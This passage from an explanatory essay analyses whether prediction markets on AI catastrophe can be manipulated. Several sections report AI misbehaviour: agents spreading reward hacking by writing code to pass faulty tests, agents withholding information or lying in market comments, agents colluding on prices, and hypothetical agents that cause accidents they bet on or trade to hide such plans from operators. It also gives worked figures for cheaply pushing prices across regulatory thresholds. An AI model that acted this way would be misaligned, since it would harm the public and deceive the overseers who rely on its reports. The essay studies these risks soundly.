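In a simulation of that model, 11 cautious traders with very different beliefs reverse only about 40% of a price push from 50% to 55%, even if none of them treats the price as evidence. They stop early because buying NO shares to bring the price down risks a loss and their funds are limited. With 61 traders, more money is available to push back, and the correction reaches 82%.

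Recent activity matters because each trade gives someone a chance to notice the mistake. An outside forecast, such as one on Metaculus, gives traders a reason to think the market price is wrong. Without one, they may think the price moved because somebody knows more than they do. If the 11 simulated traders form their beliefs by giving the market price 80% weight and their own opinion 20%, they reverse only 16% of the push. Agreement among the traders also helps. If all of them believe from the start that the probability is 50%, they reverse 52%.

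### The same test with redeemable money

Manifold's traders might have made more effort if they had been trading for real money. In late 2024, the site introduced markets in Sweepcash, a currency users could exchange for dollars at nearly one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi manipulated 110 of these markets, pushing about half up by 4 points and the rest down by 4. They used 4 points instead of the 5 in their first study because that study was already circulating and a series of identical pushes might have looked suspicious.

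The initial gap of 8 points fell to 5.9 after a day and 4.6 after six days. The correction seems faster than in the first experiment, but the smaller sample makes this uncertain, and the Sweepcash markets were also busier. Among markets with trades in the previous day, the mana markets reversed 51% of the push and the Sweepcash markets reversed 43%. These results offer little evidence that real money makes a price harder to manipulate.

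Pushing a price in these markets took $15.72 on average. Manifold closed its Sweepcash markets in February 2025, so the experiment could not track the prices for longer.

### A trader with much of the money

Rasooly and Rozzi made one small trade per market. Smart and colleagues used their simulated election market to study a "whale", a trader who has far more money than anyone else and keeps betting on the same mistaken belief.

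In their model, a trader's order is larger when the trader has more money or disagrees more with the price. Let η be the true probability, which the other traders estimate correctly on average, and W the whale's belief. If the whale has a fraction ρ of the market's money, buying and selling balance at the price m where

(1 − ρ)(η − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0.

Rearranging gives

m − η = ρ(W − η).

The error in the price equals the whale's share of the money multiplied by the error in its belief. Suppose a catastrophe contract should trade at 10 cents and a whale has 30% of the money. If the whale trades as if the probability were 50%, the price rises to 22 cents. If it trades as if the probability were zero, the price falls only to 7 cents.

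Smart and colleagues ran the simulation with 100 ordinary bettors and a whale whose belief was 10 points too high. The whale needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error, which they take as a sign of resilience. By the formula, the error at that point is 4 points. A reader might not care much about 4 points in an election forecast of 50%, but on a 10-cent contract they would raise the apparent risk by two-fifths.

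Well-informed bettors earned more when a whale was present, as Hanson and Oprea's argument would suggest. The price recovered about as quickly when the other bettors gave the market price a small or moderate weight in forming their beliefs. When they simply adopted the market price as their own belief, it recovered more slowly and swung back and forth. Bettors who were slow to accept new evidence also delayed the recovery.

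The whale in this model is wrong but has no outside incentive. A deliberate manipulator could choose when to trade and how much to reveal, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how much money they would need.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly for statistical reasons. Two hours after the Iowa trades, half of the original effect remained, but Rhode and Strumpf could no longer distinguish it from zero. Rasooly and Rozzi had 817 markets, which let them detect an average distortion of 3 points two months after their trades.

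The size of the push probably matters too. A sudden 44-point fall in a presidential candidate's chances, with no news to explain it, is an obvious opportunity for other traders, while a 5-point change looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that this is why their pushes lasted, and that a manipulator who traded repeatedly and varied the amounts could do better.

Traders in the election and racetrack markets also had more reason to trust their own judgement than traders on an obscure Manifold question, where the price may be the only estimate available. A gambler who has seen many races has some idea of what a horse's odds should be, and in October 2004 anyone could compare TradeSports prices with the polls.

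In the laboratory, manipulation succeeded only when other traders did not know its direction. The successful manipulators also had nothing to lose from bad trades, while those in the 2006 experiment bore the losses from theirs. An AI agent with an undisclosed goal would be closer to the successful manipulators, as the theory of outside incentives would predict.

Rasooly and Rozzi's model implies that a manipulated price change of a given size could last longer in a very valuable market, because reversing it would take more money and other traders might assume that such an expensive bet came from someone well informed. They have not tested this, and the quick recovery of prices on TradeSports, where people traded more than $15 million on the 2004 election, is evidence against it.

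### What this implies for a catastrophe contract

No experiment has tested manipulation of a catastrophe contract, so we can only infer how well one would resist it. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that would settle after 2025, markets with fewer than 10 traders and, in effect, most markets with prices near 0% or 100%. Many catastrophe contracts have at least two of these features. The economists excluded long-dated markets because they are less typical of other platforms, but acknowledge that such markets may be relatively easy to manipulate.

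Manifold's contract on an AI accident that kills 500 people had six traders. A newcomer with as much money as all six together would control half the traders' money and, by Smart and colleagues' formula, could move the price halfway to any figure they liked. The contract on AI wiping out humanity had 814 traders, far more than the 300 in the busiest market of the 2023–24 experiment, so it should be harder to move.

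Traders in Manifold's AI extinction market have a weaker outside benchmark, though. In the experiment, prices seemed to correct twice as fast when Metaculus had a matching question, but on AI extinction, Metaculus's 2% was already far below Manifold's 14%. If somebody pushed Manifold's price to 19%, a trader who checked Metaculus would find both the old and new prices too high by comparison.

Traders who corrected the Bush price in October 2004 could expect to be paid in less than three weeks, but someone who corrects an extinction price may have to wait until 2100, or may never be able to collect.

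If a catastrophe contract at 10% behaved like the average Manifold market in the experiment, a push to 15% would still leave it at about 13% two months later. The price could well stay higher, because such a contract has no near settlement date and no accepted benchmark.

Low prices also make upward pushes cheap. In the simplest version of Manifold's pricing rule, an automated market maker holds a pool of YES and NO shares and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. If the pool starts with 1,000 of each, moving the price from 50% to 55% takes about 106 mana. Once trading has brought the same pool to 10%, moving it up to 15% takes about 87 mana, while moving it down to 5% takes about 1,359. A campaigner who wants the risk to look higher therefore needs far less money up front than a company that wants it to look lower. But if no catastrophe happens, the company makes a profit and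 the campaigner loses the whole stake.

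## What happens when many of the traders are AI agents

The trades used to push prices in Manifold's play-money markets cost no more than the equivalent of $2 each, so nobody could earn much by reversing one. An AI agent might do it anyway, because it costs little to run. If many of the traders in a catastrophe contract were AI agents, they might correct a biased price that people would leave alone. But they might also make the same mistakes or have the same goals.

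### The case for AI traders

In the earlier example of an LMSR market with b at $100, correctly raising the price from 10% to 20% was worth $4.44 on average. An expert who needed a day to reach that estimate wouldn't bother. An agent that could do the same research for 50 cents would make a profit, and could do the same for hundreds of other contracts.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has argued that AI could get good information from markets with as little as $10 of trading. Sponsors could then afford to ask many narrow questions, such as whether a particular AI system will pass a particular safety test. A sponsor who opened a hundred of these small markets at 10% would expect to lose at most about $3,250 in total, provided that figure was right on average. An operator can also assign an agent to any question, including dull ones that people tend not to trade on.

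Agents might also correct each other. If one pushed a price for its operator's benefit, all the others could profit by trading against it, and they could notice within minutes. If agents checked every market daily, quiet markets might recover as quickly as the busy ones did in the Manifold experiment. However, the bots already trading on Manifold did not remove the distortions, so the agents would need better judgement than those bots had.

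Some evidence suggests that markets can work well without clever traders. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, recounts a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which simulated traders bid at random but could not trade at a loss. The market still allocated goods almost as efficiently as it did with human traders. But these simulated traders knew what the goods were worth to them, while traders in a prediction market have to work out what other people know. The random traders' mistakes were also unrelated to one another, which may not be true of AI agents.

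### Can agents learn from each other's trades?

Galanis tested whether AI agents can pool their information by trading. In each market, three agents bet on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three facts, each equally likely to be true or false, such as whether sales in a certain country would exceed 1 million. No agent knew all three facts, but together they always knew enough to settle the question. They took turns trading with an LMSR market maker for three, six or nine rounds.

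Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026, using eight models and four puzzles of increasing difficulty. In theory, fully rational traders would reach the right answer in all four. The easiest puzzle has three facts, all of them true. Each agent knows one fact, and YES pays if at least two are true. The first agent should move the price to 75%. The second can infer from this price that the first agent's fact is true. Its own fact is also true, so it should move the price to 100%.

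In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns of the table show how often the final price was within 10 points of the right answer.

| Puzzle | Median probability on the right answer, January | Close to right, four most capable January teams | Close to right, April models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent knows one fact; YES needs at least two true | almost 100% | 66% | 81% |
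| Each knows one fact; YES needs all three true, but one is false | almost 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Each knows one fact; YES needs all three true, and they are | 73% | 44% | 51% |
| Each knows two facts; YES needs exactly two true, but all three are | 50% | 22% | 17% |

The hardest puzzle is a disguised version of a well-known one about hats. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are each wearing a red hat. Each can see the other two hats but not their own, which could be red or white. YES pays if exactly two hats are red.

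Ann trades first. She sees two red hats, so the answer is YES if her own is white and NO if it is red, and she sets the price at 50%. If she had seen two white hats, she would have pushed the price to zero, because at most one hat could have been red. Everyone can therefore infer from the 50% price that Ben's and Cara's hats are not both white.

Ben also sees two red hats, so he leaves the price at 50%. But if Cara's hat had been white, Ben would have known from Ann's trade that his own was red. He could then have counted the red hats and moved the price to 0% or 100%. Since he didn't, Cara's hat must be red.

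Cara now knows her own hat is red and can see two more. The answer is NO, and she pushes the price to zero.

Cara's decisive clue is that Ben did not move the price. A trader in a catastrophe contract might need to reason similarly. If an alarming rumour spreads about a laboratory, and a trader with good contacts there doesn't buy YES, others should suspect that the rumour is false.

The agents did badly, and the median market price gave the right answer a 50% chance, no better than a coin toss. Judging by their written reasoning, none recognised the puzzle, although the models could describe the hat version fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately. In similar experiments, people also struggle and rarely get beyond two steps of reasoning about what others know.

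Stronger models mostly failed less confidently. In the hardest puzzle, 30% of the January markets ended more than 90 points from the right answer, compared with 10% of the April markets. The share that ended within 10 points of 50% rose from 38% to 66%. A price near 50% is less misleading than a confidently wrong one when 50% is a natural starting point, as it was here. On a catastrophe contract that should trade at 2 cents, a move towards 50 cents would be a large error, though the experiment does not show that agents would make it.

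OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since April, and these may do better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a related test in which groups of four agents discussed a choice, such as which person to hire, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were split among them. Groups running the newer Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time.

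### What did not help

In Galanis's experiment, letting agents post public comments, changing the number of trading rounds, and instructing agents to think ahead had no detectable effect on accuracy. Galanis also ran 1,728 more markets in which the agents first read a summary of the earlier results, but this did not improve accuracy.

The starting price (30%, 50% or 70%) made no difference on average either. This is encouraging for anyone worried about manipulation, because agents with good information overcame a misleading price. In the hardest puzzle, though, the worst markets did worse when the starting price was closer to the truth.

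More capable agents earned more, and each agent earned less when its rivals were more capable. The average agent lost £46 of its £1,000. A market full of weak agents could therefore attract stronger ones, much as a skilled minority on Polymarket profits from the majority's losses.

The agents' comments would have been a poor guide to what they knew. The comments averaged 40 words, compared with 83.5 for the private notes. Galanis used another AI model to judge whether each comment revealed the agent's information, withheld it or lied about it. Agents withheld information or lied more in the harder puzzles and after reading the summary of earlier results, which included the finding that comments had not affected accuracy.

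This secrecy was not part of a sensible plan. In nine-round markets, the agent that traded in round 6 became more honest in that round, although it would trade again in round 9. The other two did not become more honest on their last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. Galanis suggests that the agents were reacting to the numbers 3, 6 and 9, which appeared in their instructions as possible market lengths. Bluffing and then profiting from the correction requires planning several trades ahead, so these models would probably have been bad at it.

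### A hundred copies are not a hundred opinions

Averaging many forecasts works well when their errors are unrelated, because some are too high and others too low. Suppose each of n forecasts has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by n², which simplifies to

σ²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

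Adding forecasts shrinks (1 − ρ)/n but leaves ρ as it was. If a single forecast is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average is typically off by:

| Forecasts | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |

With a correlation of 0.77, a hundred forecasts are worth about 1.3 independent ones. The average of two independent forecasts would be off by about 7 points, which is less than the error from averaging a thousand of these correlated ones.

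The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models came from different companies, yet their errors were far more alike than those of human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Copies of a single model would presumably make even more similar errors.

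But some of that correlation doesn't come from shared mistakes. Spiro measured each error as the gap between the forecast and what happened. If an event with a true probability of 10% happens, every model that correctly said 10% is off by 90 points in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that studies can find agreement between models simply because some questions are easy and others hard. The models in Spiro's study are also old now, and they answered from a short description of each question. Agents that search for news might differ more, or they might differ less if they all found the same articles.

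All three models also leaned towards YES, by 7 to 14 points on average. The variance formula leaves out this bias, and adding more copies would not reduce it. The lean on a 2% risk may differ from the average across all questions, but even a small fraction of 7 points would matter on a catastrophe contract.

Copies are more useful if their operators give them different information. One agent could read safety reports while another follows chip shipments. But copies given the same task can behave very similarly. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 of them gave their own version of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where their instructions and histories will differ.

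Other traders may not realise how few opinions are behind a price. Suppose people with $10,000 between them put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and a hundred agents with $100 each all use the same model, which gives 4%. If the price settles at the money-weighted average, it will be 7 cents. A person who sees a hundred wallets buying NO might lower their own estimate, although all hundred rely on the same judgement. Limits on linked accounts wouldn't prevent this if the agents belonged to a hundred unrelated customers.

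### Collusion without communication

Agents with accurate information can also keep some of it out of the price. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a version of the Kyle model in which two informed traders trade in the same market repeatedly. In each period, both learn the value of a new asset and decide how much to trade, while other traders trade at random.

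Two informed traders would each earn more if both placed smaller orders, because these reveal less and leave the price further from the asset's value. But either could gain by trading more heavily while the other held back.

Suppose a contract trades at 10 cents, and both traders learn that it is worth 40. If each order moves the price by a fixed amount, the model's formulas imply that the traders would push the price to 30 cents on average if they competed. If they formed a cartel, they would stop at 25 cents and each would earn 12.5% more.

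The simulated traders were learning algorithms that could not communicate. Each kept a table of how well different orders had worked in different situations. It chose orders at random at first, then increasingly chose the one with the best record. In markets with little random trading, the algorithms eventually earned about 10% more than competing traders would, which is roughly three-quarters of the way from competitive profit to a cartel's profit. In the example, that corresponds to a price of about 27.5 cents.

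The two algorithms sustained their extra profit by punishing heavy trading. Both limited their trading as long as the previous price had moved only moderately. After a large move, which usually meant that someone had traded heavily, both traded heavily for the next period or two and their profits fell. When Dou and colleagues hid past prices from the algorithms, the extra profit disappeared.

When there was a lot of random trading, prices no longer showed who had traded heavily, but the algorithms still earned too much because they learned badly. If a large order was unlucky, it lost a lot of money, so the algorithm gave it a low score and rarely tried it again. If an order was lucky, it got a high score, but the algorithm kept using it until the score became realistic. Both algorithms therefore became too cautious, which raised both their profits.

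In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because collusion requires a secret agreement, and the algorithms had none. This matters for deciding whether anyone has done wrong, but the price is less informative whether or not the algorithms colluded.

These algorithms are quite different from AI agents built on language models. They also needed at least 20 million periods to settle into a stable pattern, with every asset paying out at the end of its period, whereas a contract on AI catastrophe by 2100 pays out once.

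Newer algorithms can learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two firms using such algorithms to price their products and found that the algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of the simulations, they learned punishments that made it unprofitable to undercut the other firm.

Language models may need hardly any learning to coordinate prices. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same amount. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. An order book is also public, so trading agents could watch each other in a similar way, although none of these studies tested agents on a prediction market.

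### When agents share a goal

Traders who collude for profit still move the price towards the truth, but not far enough. They also have an incentive to betray each other, and in Dou and colleagues' simulations, collusion weakened as the number of informed traders grew. Agents that share a goal for the price itself could instead push it away from the truth, and more of them could make the error larger.

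Suppose an LMSR market with b at $10,000 correctly shows a 10% risk, and ten agents would each gain $100 for every point the price falls. If each agent considers only its own gain, they will stop at 5.1%, where a single agent would also stop. They would all benefit from a lower price, but any agent that pushed it further would expect to lose more on the trade than it gained from the drop. If they instead consider the group's total gain, they will push the price down to 0.9%. Together they would expect to lose $1,524 on the trades and gain $9,083 from the lower price.

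Copies of one model might manage this without communicating, if each assumed that the others would make the same choice. But agents that act alike don't necessarily cooperate. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do worse if everyone does, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time.

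A shared goal would also leave fewer traders who might correct the price. In the example of Alice and Bob, Bob corrects Alice's trade because he has no stake in the result. If both were copies of an AI agent whose goal was a low price, Bob might leave the price where Alice put it. He would do this only if the low price was worth more to him than the profit he expected from correcting it.

There is no evidence that current AI agents share a goal like this. If one model did have such a goal, agents running on other models could still correct the price, as long as they had enough money and did not share that goal.

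### Cheating that spreads

Agents may also pick up behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026) studied this with about 20,000 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents worked on programming problems and did not trade. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could report the fault or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code designed to pass the test.

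When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but 94% did when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. An AI reviewer marked all but one of 172 cheats as rejected, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of agents with none. All the cheating happened on one of the two problems Vaid gave the networks. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

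The agents may have seen a cheat accepted and concluded that cheating was allowed, or they may have just learned a method that worked. Either could happen in a prediction market. Because Polymarket's trades are public, an agent looking for successful strategies could find and copy one that relied on misleading other traders. Nobody appears to have tested whether agents would do this.

Some agents resisted cheating. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after a second. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning.

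The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a similar episode at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to exploit the scoring system, and the trick spread through a shared library and then through messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure. Others later objected to the cheating without human prompting.

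## When traders can cause the event or sway the response

An AI agent that manipulates a price usually doesn't change the risk itself, but some traders can. An engineer can skip a safety check, and an agent with access to a laboratory's computers might be able to cause the accident it has bet on. A price can also change the risk if a regulator responds to it.

### The reward for causing an event

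Suppose an LMSR market with a liquidity parameter b of $10,000 shows a 10% chance of a serious but survivable AI accident. A trader who intends to cause the accident can push the price close to 100% and make almost b·ln 10, or $23,026. A trader who can prevent it can push the price close to zero and make almost b·ln(1/0.9), or $1,054. The market pays about 22 times as much for causing the accident as for preventing it. Order books have a similar imbalance, because a YES share bought at 10 cents can gain 90 cents, while a NO share bought at 90 cents can gain only 10.

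A trader can also profit from partial control over the event. Under the LMSR's expected-profit formula, a trader who changes the true risk and then trades on the new figure earns more the further the risk moves from the market price, in either direction. If the price and the true risk both start at 10%, raising the risk to 26% earns about as much as eliminating it.

Few people would cause a disaster for $23,026, especially if they might go to prison. But an AI agent told to maximise an account balance might not give much weight to the harm or the punishment.

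In *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) looked for payment rules that never reward harm. Their examples include a terrorist who profits from a market on attacks and an employee who bets that a product will be late and then sabotages it. They begin with a single expert whose pay depends on the forecast and the outcome, under a rule that makes expected pay highest when the forecast is honest. Let G(p) be what an honest expert expects to earn when the true risk of catastrophe is p. The expert has no financial reason to raise the risk if G never increases with p.

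Ordinary rules fail this test. Suppose the expert receives $100 minus $100 times the squared error of the forecast. Then

G(p) = $100·(1 − p + p²),

which is lowest at 50% and equally high at 0% and 100%. An expert who can make a catastrophe certain earns as much as one who can rule it out. A fixed bonus of $100 if there is no catastrophe corrects this. It doesn't depend on the forecast, so the expert still does best by being honest.

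| True risk | Expected pay without the bonus | Expected pay with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $200 |
| 10% | $91 | $181 |
| 50% | $75 | $125 |
| 90% | $91 | $101 |
| 100% | $100 | $100 |

The bonuses become expensive when there are many experts. Most payments under a market scoring rule cancel between traders, but the bonuses can't, because every trader who might do harm needs one. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cheapest harmless scheme for n traders requires n times the subsidy of the cheapest ordinary one. They conclude that opening the market to everyone may be impractical, since people would sign up just to collect the subsidy. One operator could easily do this by registering a thousand AI agents.

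An organisation could still use such a scheme internally. For example, an AI laboratory could give its own forecasting agents NO shares on accidents they might be able to cause and forbid them to sell, since the $100 bonus is equivalent to 100 free NO shares. This would ensure that the scheme doesn't add a motive for harm, but an agent that had some other reason to cause an accident, or didn't care about its payout, could still cause one.

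### Traders who vote on the outcome

Sometimes the traders decide the outcome directly. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das analyse a contract that pays the average of two votes, each either 0 or 1. The two traders, again called Alice and Bob, each have a private clue about the right answer, and an honest vote reports that clue. The market opens at 50 cents. Alice trades, Bob may trade, and then both vote. If Bob doesn't trade, he votes honestly.

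If Bob is likely to trade, the two can collude without speaking. Under the LMSR, Alice might push the price down to 20 cents. Bob then pushes it to zero, and both vote 0 regardless of their clues. With b at $10,000, Alice makes $4,700 and Bob $2,231.

Alice stops at 20 cents because at any lower price Bob would earn more by voting against her. He could vote 1, which would make the contract pay 50 cents, and profit by moving the price back up to 50. At 20 cents he expects to make $2,231 whichever way he votes.

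The final price in this case predicts the payout perfectly, but a reader learns little from it about the clues. It reflects the clues properly only if Bob is very likely to stay out of the market. Under the LMSR, that probability must be at least 80%, and the requirement rises to 96% in one of Chakraborty and Das's examples.

Owners of the UMA cryptocurrency are in a similar position on Polymarket if they hold shares in a contract whose outcome they vote on. People could reasonably disagree about whether an AI caused an accident, so a voter with a large stake could vote for the more profitable answer. The model has only two voters, though, and each has much more influence than one owner among many would.

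### What an agent's trades reveal about its plans

Once Alice has pushed the price down, Bob knows how she will vote, because voting 1 would reduce her profit. An AI agent's trades could reveal its plans in the same way. If an agent working at a laboratory suddenly bought YES on an accident there, its operator would have good reason to investigate.

Suppose 1% of such agents are planning to cause an accident. Of these, 90% would buy YES heavily, compared with 2% of the others, perhaps because they had found a safety problem or made a mistake. An agent that buys heavily would then have a 31% chance of planning an accident, up from 1%.

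The agent could hide by buying less, but it would give up most of its profit. If it caused the accident after pushing the price from 10% to 90%, it would make $21,972, compared with $1,823 if it had pushed the price only to 12%. It could hide better by spreading its purchases across many anonymous wallets.

Agents may also know things about each other. A copy of a model might be able to predict what other copies would do if they could switch off a monitoring system. A laboratory could open an internal market on that question and let the copy trade. The copy's bet would be better evidence than its answer in an interview, because a wrong bet loses money.

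But this works only if the agent values the money more than the plan. An agent determined to cause an accident might buy NO to reassure its operator. Pushing the price from 10% to 5% would cost it $6,931 once the accident happened, which may not matter to it. The agents whose trades would reveal the most are those that want to cause an accident for profit, and they wouldn't have that motive without the market.

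### Moving the number that settles a contract

A trader can sometimes change how a contract settles without changing the event that readers care about. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* examines Polymarket contracts that pay $1 if bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Polymarket settled them on a single reading of bitcoin's price across several exchanges. A trader who held YES could therefore buy bitcoin in the last few seconds, lift the price above the starting level and collect.

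After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, net buying or selling of bitcoin on the exchange Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. It rose most when the result was close. Bitcoin's price then partly reversed within ten seconds, which would be unlikely if the trades had reflected real news. In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 of the $1 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance, so a small betting market disturbed a much larger one.

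The economists then looked at the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading. When this trading went against a side that Polymarket had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They classed 821 wallets as manipulators, which together made $8.2 million in these windows over two months. That total is hard to interpret because they identified the wallets by their profits, so some may just have been lucky.

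More convincing evidence came after August 2026, when Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price, soon taken over the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds then had only a sixth of its former effect. The unusual late trading largely disappeared, and the pushes that remained no longer changed who won. A similar contract with a 15-minute window had shown little sign of manipulation even under the old rule.

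A catastrophe contract can have the same weakness if it depends on one number. Manifold's contract on an AI loss of control requires at least $100 million in damage. If the first estimate after an accident was $97 million, a trader could profit by inflating a few insurance claims, and an AI agent could write hundreds of them. Using several independent estimates made over some months would make such fraud harder, but it would not stop a trader from causing another $3 million in real damage.

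### A warning that prevents what it predicts

Suppose a regulator will restrict an AI system if the price of a catastrophe contract reaches 10%. The restrictions would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 2%. Traders know all of this.

If a regulator acts only when the price is at least 10%, there may be no price that matches the risk. Suppose acting cuts the risk from 20% to 2%. Any price of 10% or more is then too high, because the regulator acts and the risk falls to 2%. Any price below 10% is too low, because the regulator does nothing and the risk stays at 20%.

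*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes the same problem in a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. One group of patients has a 90% chance of dying without the care and a 20% chance with it. The most accurate possible forecast is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the care. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would give that forecast, and 90% of the patients would die.

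Uncertainty about the regulator makes a consistent price possible. If traders think there is a probability a that it will act, a YES share is worth

20 − 18a cents.

The share is worth 10 cents when a is about 56%. A more dangerous system might have a 40% risk that restrictions would cut to 4%. Its share would be worth 40 − 36a cents, which is also 10 cents when a is about 83%. Both systems could therefore trade at the same price, although one is twice as dangerous. If the regulator were certain to restrict the first system, its price would be 2 cents. A harmless-looking system with a 5% risk and no restrictions would trade at 5 cents, so a reader who compared the prices would think it more dangerous than the first.

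*Market-Based Corrective Actions*, by the economists Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, studies this problem in share prices. Directors may replace a chief executive after the company's shares fall, and supervisors may step in when a bank's securities lose value. Traders expect this, so the price already includes the likely benefit of the intervention and may no longer show how bad the underlying problem is. The paper finds that the price and the decision-maker's own information complement each other. In the example, a 2-cent price could mean that a system is safe, or that it is dangerous and everyone expects the regulator to restrict it. An inspection could distinguish the two, even if it was too crude to measure the risk exactly.

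Informed traders may also avoid trading on what they know. Suppose one trader discovers the 20% risk while YES trades at 5 cents. Each share is worth 20 cents if nobody else finds out, but only 2 cents if the trader's purchases alert the regulator and it imposes restrictions. Buying at 5 cents is unprofitable on average if the chance of restrictions exceeds about 83%. Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) find that informed investors in this position avoid large trades when they have bad news. The regulator then misses the warning it hoped to get from the market.

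Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, conclude that a government sometimes does best to commit to relying less on prices, so that traders will continue to provide the information in them.

### Pushing a price across a line

A trader who is paid for every point a price moves has the same incentive to move it at any price. If the payment instead depends on the price crossing a threshold, a small change is extremely valuable to the trader near the threshold and worthless far from it.

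Suppose the price is 10.5% a minute before the regulator reads it, and restrictions would cost an AI company $1 million. In the LMSR market with b at $10,000, the company's agent can lower the price to 9.9% by spending $588 on NO shares. The regulator then does nothing, so the true risk is 20%. The agent expects to lose $64 on its trade, but the company avoids the $1 million cost.

Traders who would normally correct the price have little reason to undo the push. A YES share bought at 9.9 cents is worth 20 cents while the regulator does nothing, but anyone who buys enough to bring the price back above the 10-cent threshold will trigger the restrictions and be left with shares worth 2 cents.

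Forcing the regulator to act is just as easy. If the price were 9.5%, a campaign group could raise it to 10% at an expected cost of about $44. With two such groups in the market, the decision might depend on whose order arrived last.

A gradual response is less fragile. If the chance of restrictions rises steadily from zero at a price of zero to 100% at a price of 20%, there is one consistent price, about 10.5%. But each one-point change in the price still changes the chance of restrictions by 5 percentage points, which is worth $50,000 to the company, so the market is too small for the decision that depends on it.

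### Conditional markets and their flaw

The usual remedy is to open a separate market for each option. One contract pays if a catastrophe happens under strict rules, and the other pays if one happens under light rules. When the regulator chooses, bets on the other option are refunded. Hanson's futarchy relies on such markets. In the example, the two contracts should trade at 2% and 20%. Those prices are consistent because neither depends on which option the regulator will choose.

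Conditional markets have a particular advantage for extinction risk because traders who value money less after a catastrophe will push both prices down but not necessarily change their order. If a dollar afterwards is worth a tenth as much, the prices fall to 0.2% and 2.4%, and the strict rules still look safer. If it is worth nothing, both prices fall to zero and no longer show which rules are safer.

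The flaw is that a trader can lie for free about the option the regulator rejects. Suppose a trader discovers that the risk under light rules is really 5%, not 20%. Correcting only that price earns nothing, because the regulator will still choose the strict rules and the bet will be void. But if the trader also pushes the price for strict rules from 2% to 6%, the regulator will choose the light rules. The false bet is then void, and the honest one has an expected profit of $939 if b is $10,000. This raises the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 5%, even though the trader has no interest in which rules apply.

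Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is hard to avoid. If a decision-maker asks one expert about each option and always takes the one that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can guarantee honest advice. Hudson recounts their example, restated here as a regulator's choice between two safety rules that leave a 50% and a 75% chance of a minor accident. An expert paid by the logarithmic score, with b at $100, expects −$69 if the regulator picks the first rule and −$56 if it picks the second, because a 75% chance is easier to predict than a 50% chance. The expert therefore claims that the first rule carries an 80% risk, and the regulator picks the second, more dangerous rule.

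The preference for predictable outcomes could be more harmful when the event is a catastrophe. Under the same score, a forecaster would expect to do slightly better if the catastrophe had a 99% chance of happening than if it had a 2% chance. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) raises a similar concern about AI systems whose forecasts affect what they forecast.

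### Do people exploit the flaw?

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested this with paid volunteers in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*. Each of two urns held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black. The traders knew the numbers, while a computerised decision-maker used only the prices to choose an urn, with the goal of drawing a black ball. Traders could sometimes earn more by misleading it into choosing the worse urn.

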